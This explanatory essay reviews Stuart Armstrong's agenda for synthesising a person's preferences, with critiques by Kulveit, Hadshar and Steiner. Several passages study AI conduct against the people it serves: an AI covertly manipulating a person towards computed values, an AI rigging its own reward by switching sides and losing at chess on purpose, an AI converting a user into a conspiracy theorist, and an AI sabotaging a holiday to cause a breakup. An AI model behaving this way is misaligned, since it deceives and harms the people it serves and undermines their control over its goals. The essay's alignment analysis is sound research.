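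A weighted sum handles a preference for a pure theory badly, because it resolves most conflicts by partly satisfying each preference, and partial satisfaction is worth almost nothing here. Suppose total utilitarianism has weight 60 and H's other moral views have a combined weight of 40. Extra weight for simple theories might raise the 60 to 360, making U_H 90% total utilitarian, but no finite increase would make it 100%. For that, H's meta-preferences would have to reduce the weight of every rival view to 0. If one rival kept even a tiny weight, H would lose nearly everything else they valued and still not have a pure theory.

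Armstrong considered a bonus for the overall simplicity of the result. This brings back the circularity, because the result and the bonus each depend on the other. The agenda avoids the problem with a rule that H may not require U_H itself to be simple.

His other, more ordinary example concerns the 2018 method, in which the AI sets a preference's weight by forecasting. It considers futures in which H forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI, and averages the weights H would give the preference, counting each later day slightly less. If H is equally likely to end up giving a preference a weight of 0 or 10, the AI uses 5. H then lives in a world run according to a weight that H doesn't hold in either future.

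H could reasonably want to agree with the values the AI is acting on. But an AI that took this wish into account would have a reason to manipulate H towards 5, which H might well object to. Armstrong thought the difficulty comes when H wants to grow morally and also wants the AI to follow whatever values result. An AI could allow moral growth alone, if someone managed to define it.

### Is it a problem to have many stable outcomes?

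In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argue that most proposals for aligning AI with a person neglect that people aren't aligned with themselves. They picture a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and some mechanism that turns these into action. "What the person wants" could mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

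Armstrong's procedure keeps a person's conflicting preferences but replaces the way the person resolves them. *The self-unalignment problem* illustrates the danger with someone who asks an AI to choose a holiday for them and their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that the person really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to cause the breakup.

Kulveit and Hadshar think that meta-preferences, used naively, only move the conflict up a level. H ends up with several stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, possibly infinitely many, and still has no way to choose between them. The two opponents of weight 10 are an exact example. Every split that adds up to 10 is stable, including one that ignores arguments completely and one that ignores feelings completely. Averaging picks 5 and 5 because the designer chose to treat all orderings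 equally.

One commenter accepted all of this but wasn't worried by it. The commenter argued that any process with a unique answer must favour that answer somewhere, and that plenty of the stable outcomes are good, so it is enough to build a reasoning process that people trust by their own standards. Kulveit replied that he worried less about the number of outcomes than about people setting up a process they don't understand and getting a bad outcome. He would trust humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of language models that deliberated for just as long and decided how to train their successors. The commenter thought this was fair.

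They disagree about very little. Having many stable outcomes is harmless if most of them are acceptable and the method for choosing among them isn't perverse. Armstrong makes a similar assumption when he says that many different versions of U_H would be adequate. That assumption is plausible for a 45/55 mix of two moral theories, but much less so for the two extreme splits between feelings and arguments, which would produce very different people.

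Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, gives the most developed defence of accepting this. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. Steiner denies that a person has one set of true values, though people often apply the law to value learning by assuming that such a set exists and that an AI's estimate will always miss it. Preferences belong to models of a person, and several models can fit the same facts. One may describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin and another as not wanting it, even though both describe the same behaviour. On this view, Goodhart's law means that a world that is extremely good according to one reasonable model may be bad according to others.

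An AI therefore has to choose how to model people, and Steiner wants it to model them the way they want to be modelled. This is circular, because the AI needs some model of people to find out what they want. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the sequence, Steiner acknowledges the self-reference and calls it acceptable. Steiner argues that some starting point is unavoidable, since even the decision to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution resembles a meta-preference.

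Steiner thinks some ways out of the circle are better than others. An AI that settled every evenly balanced moral question by picking the answer that led to the most paperclips would be behaving badly, even if each answer was defensible on its own. He also wants AIs to be cautious where models disagree. If nine models of H's tastes rate a meal at 2 out of 10 and a tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10, a simple average strongly favours the meal, but he would give more weight to the pessimistic models.

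Steiner regards much of this as close to Armstrong's thinking, though he avoids utility functions and is less keen to build imperfect models with today's tools. His defence makes self-reference seem reasonable but doesn't provide a procedure. His list of unsolved problems includes how to elicit higher-order preferences and how to turn them into changes in the way an AI learns values. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he had also written that if he didn't trust an AI, more steps of meta-reasoning would make him trust it even less.

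### False convergence

Armstrong has warned that a self-referential process can settle on the wrong values. He told the Future of Life Institute that self-consistency is a local condition, since it only requires a morality to meet its own standards. A process that searches for self-consistency could move arbitrarily far from H's original values before it stops.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an earlier post, explains why errors make this worse. Preserving human cultures is hard to reconcile with individual freedom. Dropping either value at any point makes the problem much easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to return because nothing in the simplified system requires it. Mistakes therefore tend to make the process stop too early. Someone exploring a possible future could also become so attached to it that they overwrite their own objections.

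The first row of the table is a small version of this. Repeated updating settles at 10 and 0, which is stable but leaves H with no trust in arguments. Averaging avoids this because it stops after one pass through each ordering and doesn't test for stability. The example of the ten mutually supporting preferences shows that averaging can still take H far from where they started.

Armstrong's suggested remedies included reducing errors in the process, specifying the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad stable states look like in order to avoid them. A commenter proposed that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality less complex. Armstrong had similarly suggested that the result should be about as complex as human values. But consistency is hard to separate from simplicity. Another commenter pointed out that someone who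 stops applying different moral rules to people of different races becomes more consistent and also has a simpler morality.

Other commenters questioned whether values should converge at all. One suggested that a value system might not be both nice and stable, in which case people should accept some instability. Kaj Sotala thought values would keep changing with society, so it might be better to ask what kind of process people want than what final state they want. By contrast, Armstrong's case for a utility function assumes that preferences will settle anyway.

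## When the person rejects the values computed for them

If an AI tells H that U_H is what H really prefers, H may well answer "no", whatever U_H contains. This kind of reaction is very common. In 2018 Armstrong wasn't sure that it was much of a problem, but by 2019 he considered it more worrying in practice than preferences that explicitly contradict themselves. He told the Future of Life Institute that it was one of his two main conceptual worries. The other was how people could keep improving morally without their values simply drifting at random.

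He called the reaction an informal Gödel statement, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical sentences that refer to their own unprovability. In its strict form, the preference is "reject any U_H computed by any synthesis process". If H rejects the first U_H and the procedure changes it to accommodate H, H will reject the new version too, because it also comes from a synthesis process. Unlike "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which had a fixed point at half its original weight, the strict refusal has no fixed point, because it applies to every possible output and can be satisfied only by not using the procedure.

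### The objection as a cost

Armstrong thinks almost everyone has this preference, but only weakly. In a weighted sum, a weak preference can't rule out any outcome, so it only makes some outcomes less attractive. In 2018 he suggested that if H will object equally whatever the AI does, the AI may as well ignore the objection. If H objects more in some circumstances than in others, the AI can try to reduce the objection and trade it off against H's other values.

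Suppose an outcome the AI imposes scores 10 on H's other preferences, and one that H and the AI work out together scores 8. The table adds a third option, in which nobody computes a U_H and H has nothing to object to.

| Option | Score before the objection | Net score if H mainly objects to imposition | Net score if H objects equally to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI imposes the outcome | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
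| H and the AI build it together | 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Nobody computes U_H | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If H mainly objects to imposition, building the outcome together is best, and it would still beat imposition as long as H's objection to building it together was below 4. If H objects equally to both, the objection doesn't change which is better, so an AI choosing between them can ignore it.

The third option complicates this, because an equal objection of 6 moves it from worst to best of the three. Armstrong's suggestion therefore helps decide how to synthesise H's preferences, but not whether to do so. On that question, he argues in the agenda that any future largely determined by AI will contain some answer to what people want, even if nobody has worked one out explicitly. If he is right, the third option may not remain available for long.

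### Objecting to the process

Armstrong explains why the objection might vary by calling it a "gratification", a term he introduces in *Gratification: a useful concept, maybe new* for a preference about how something comes about rather than about the result. For example, he likes to win games with an ingenious strategy of his own, and to understand mathematical concepts himself even when he fully trusts that they are correct. People accept somewhat worse results for such things, just as H gives up 2 points in the table to have a say.

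On this reading, people reject U_H because they don't want values imposed on them, not because they have a better set in mind. Armstrong expects they would accept the result more readily if they were asked for feedback and could adjust the final version. He thinks it would also help if the AI were humble and appreciative and presented the result in a way that suited their self-image. But the AI's manner and presentation give H no control over U_H, so an AI could use them to win acceptance for values that H had no part in choosing.

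The procedure can handle the objection more easily if it is a gratification. "I want a say in what my values are" is then a preference about H's own life, rather than a condition on the finished U_H, which the procedure doesn't let H set. Armstrong counts almost all gratifications as identity preferences, which the procedure combines by default with a smoothed minimum, so the AI couldn't easily make up for ignoring this wish by satisfying H's other identity preferences.

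Some refusals, however, will be about the content. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expected people to reject a synthesis especially when they could explore it and find the counterintuitive parts. Some of those parts may be real mistakes, which an AI would miss if it treated every "no" as a wish for more involvement. One way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart would be to present the same U_H through different processes and see whether the objection changes, as it should only if it is about the process.

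### Wanting to agree with the AI

H may also want to agree with the AI, which gives the AI a reason to steer H towards a weight of 5 when H would otherwise end up at 0 or 10. Armstrong's liposuction example shows how such a split could arise. H has never thought about the operation, and will oppose it if the first description H hears begins "lazy people can cheat by...", but won't mind it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by...".

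H's own wish for agreement gives the AI a motive to steer H, even if the AI's goal is well designed. Armstrong noted that such steering might not always be possible.

H can also come to reject a U_H that they once accepted. Suppose the procedure uses H's present beliefs about what they would want if they were poor. What they actually wanted would depend partly on whether medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or a bad investment had made them poor. If the AI still acted on the earlier prediction, H could rail against their past self. Armstrong regards this as a partial version of the same Gödel-like problem.

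### Involving the person

Armstrong's 2019 remedies rely on the procedure constructing U_H rather than discovering it, which leaves some latitude about the result. He first suggests involving H in the construction, so that H is more willing to accept U_H. The AI could also produce an initial U_H and refine it through further interaction.

Both remedies could lead to the jointly built outcome in the table, but they also give the AI more opportunity to influence H. One-step hypotheticals limit this influence because they are short, whereas a long collaboration doesn't. If the AI is already acting on a draft of U_H, it also has an incentive to influence H's answers.

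*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for an AI that learns its goal while pursuing it. Learning is unriggable if the AI's actions cannot change, on average, the goal it learns, and uninfluenceable if that goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not alter.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which will bring a reward of 10, or a doctor, which will bring 1. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother, so the learning is riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer, and the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the learning is unriggable because the chances are 50/50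 whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

Another example shows why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to getting the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the learning is unriggable. The AI will still make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

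Under the stricter standard, H's feedback should reveal preferences that don't depend on how the AI conducts the conversation. This is plausible for preferences H already holds firmly, but much less so for those H forms during the conversation, which are the ones where being involved would give H the most say.

### Manipulating the person

Armstrong suggests that if people were confident that U_H was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate H's preferences towards it. When a commenter asked why, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, so they would probably reject U_H in favour of a subtly different version, insisting that no machine could tell them what they prefer.

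This fits badly with the rest of the agenda, which is supposed to prevent the AI from influencing what it learns. Armstrong also expects H's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting H to want U_H, and subtle manipulation has the same aim, though it is less violent.

Finalising U_H would prevent changes to H from affecting what the AI learns, but only if the AI stopped learning from H. The AI then couldn't refine U_H through interaction, and H couldn't correct mistakes. H's agreement also wouldn't show that U_H was safe, since the AI would have produced that agreement.

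Manipulation also does poorly on the numbers in the table. If it removed H's objection completely, the imposed outcome would keep its full score of 10, compared with 7 for the jointly built one. But H probably also dislikes being manipulated, and if that dislike has a weight above 3, building the outcome together is still better. H's objection to open imposition has a weight of 6, so the objection to covert imposition is unlikely to be as low as 3.

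A commenter added that if people discovered the manipulation, they might rebel even more and trust the AI less. Suppose discovery doubled H's objection to 12, bringing the outcome's score to −2. Manipulation would then be worth trying only if the chance of discovery was below one in four, even if H didn't mind manipulation in itself.

It is also unclear how well covert influence works. In a preregistered field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations,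 while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The experiment measured an opinion about a policy, not values, and its chatbot could not raise the subject itself. Armstrong imagines an AI with a detailed model of H's mind, which might be far more effective. Still, the result gives little reason to choose manipulation over openly explaining U_H and arguing for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that AI could be very persuasive in open conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes in its studies of UK policy.

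The worry about discovery has some indirect support. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who saw a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before talking to it were less persuaded on all 60 UK policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. But they knew the aim in advance, and finding out later that a trusted AI had been manipulating them could have a different, perhaps stronger, effect.

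### Letting U_H change

The commenter who raised the risk of discovery proposed letting people change U_H whenever they think they want something else. Over time, they might learn that being capricious with their AI doesn't serve them well. The proposal gives H control and allows for moral growth, which Armstrong thinks many people value partly as a gratification. But it gives up some of the stability that made him want a utility function.

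It also raises the question of which version of U_H the AI should try to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see more of them. Suppose the AI judges each action by Bob's preferences at the time. It loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy theory but gains 100 for each later one, so over more than two steps its best plan is to convert him. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way.

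Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences change. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. They also found that changing the story while keeping the same mathematics could make the influence seem desirable, so a formula can't always distinguish education from manipulation.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by using what the AI would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For H, this could mean updating U_H according to how H's values would have developed without the AI's interference. The 2018 method similarly relied on futures free of undue influence, though Armstrong admitted that he still had to define them properly. Even with a good definition, the AI would sometimes have to override changes H asked for because H wouldn't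 have wanted them without the AI's influence, and H might well object to that too.

Armstrong has also suggested that H might agree to freeze their preferences, partly under the AI's guidance. H's consent would make this less of an imposition, but the AI's guidance could influence that consent, and H might later resent being bound by it.
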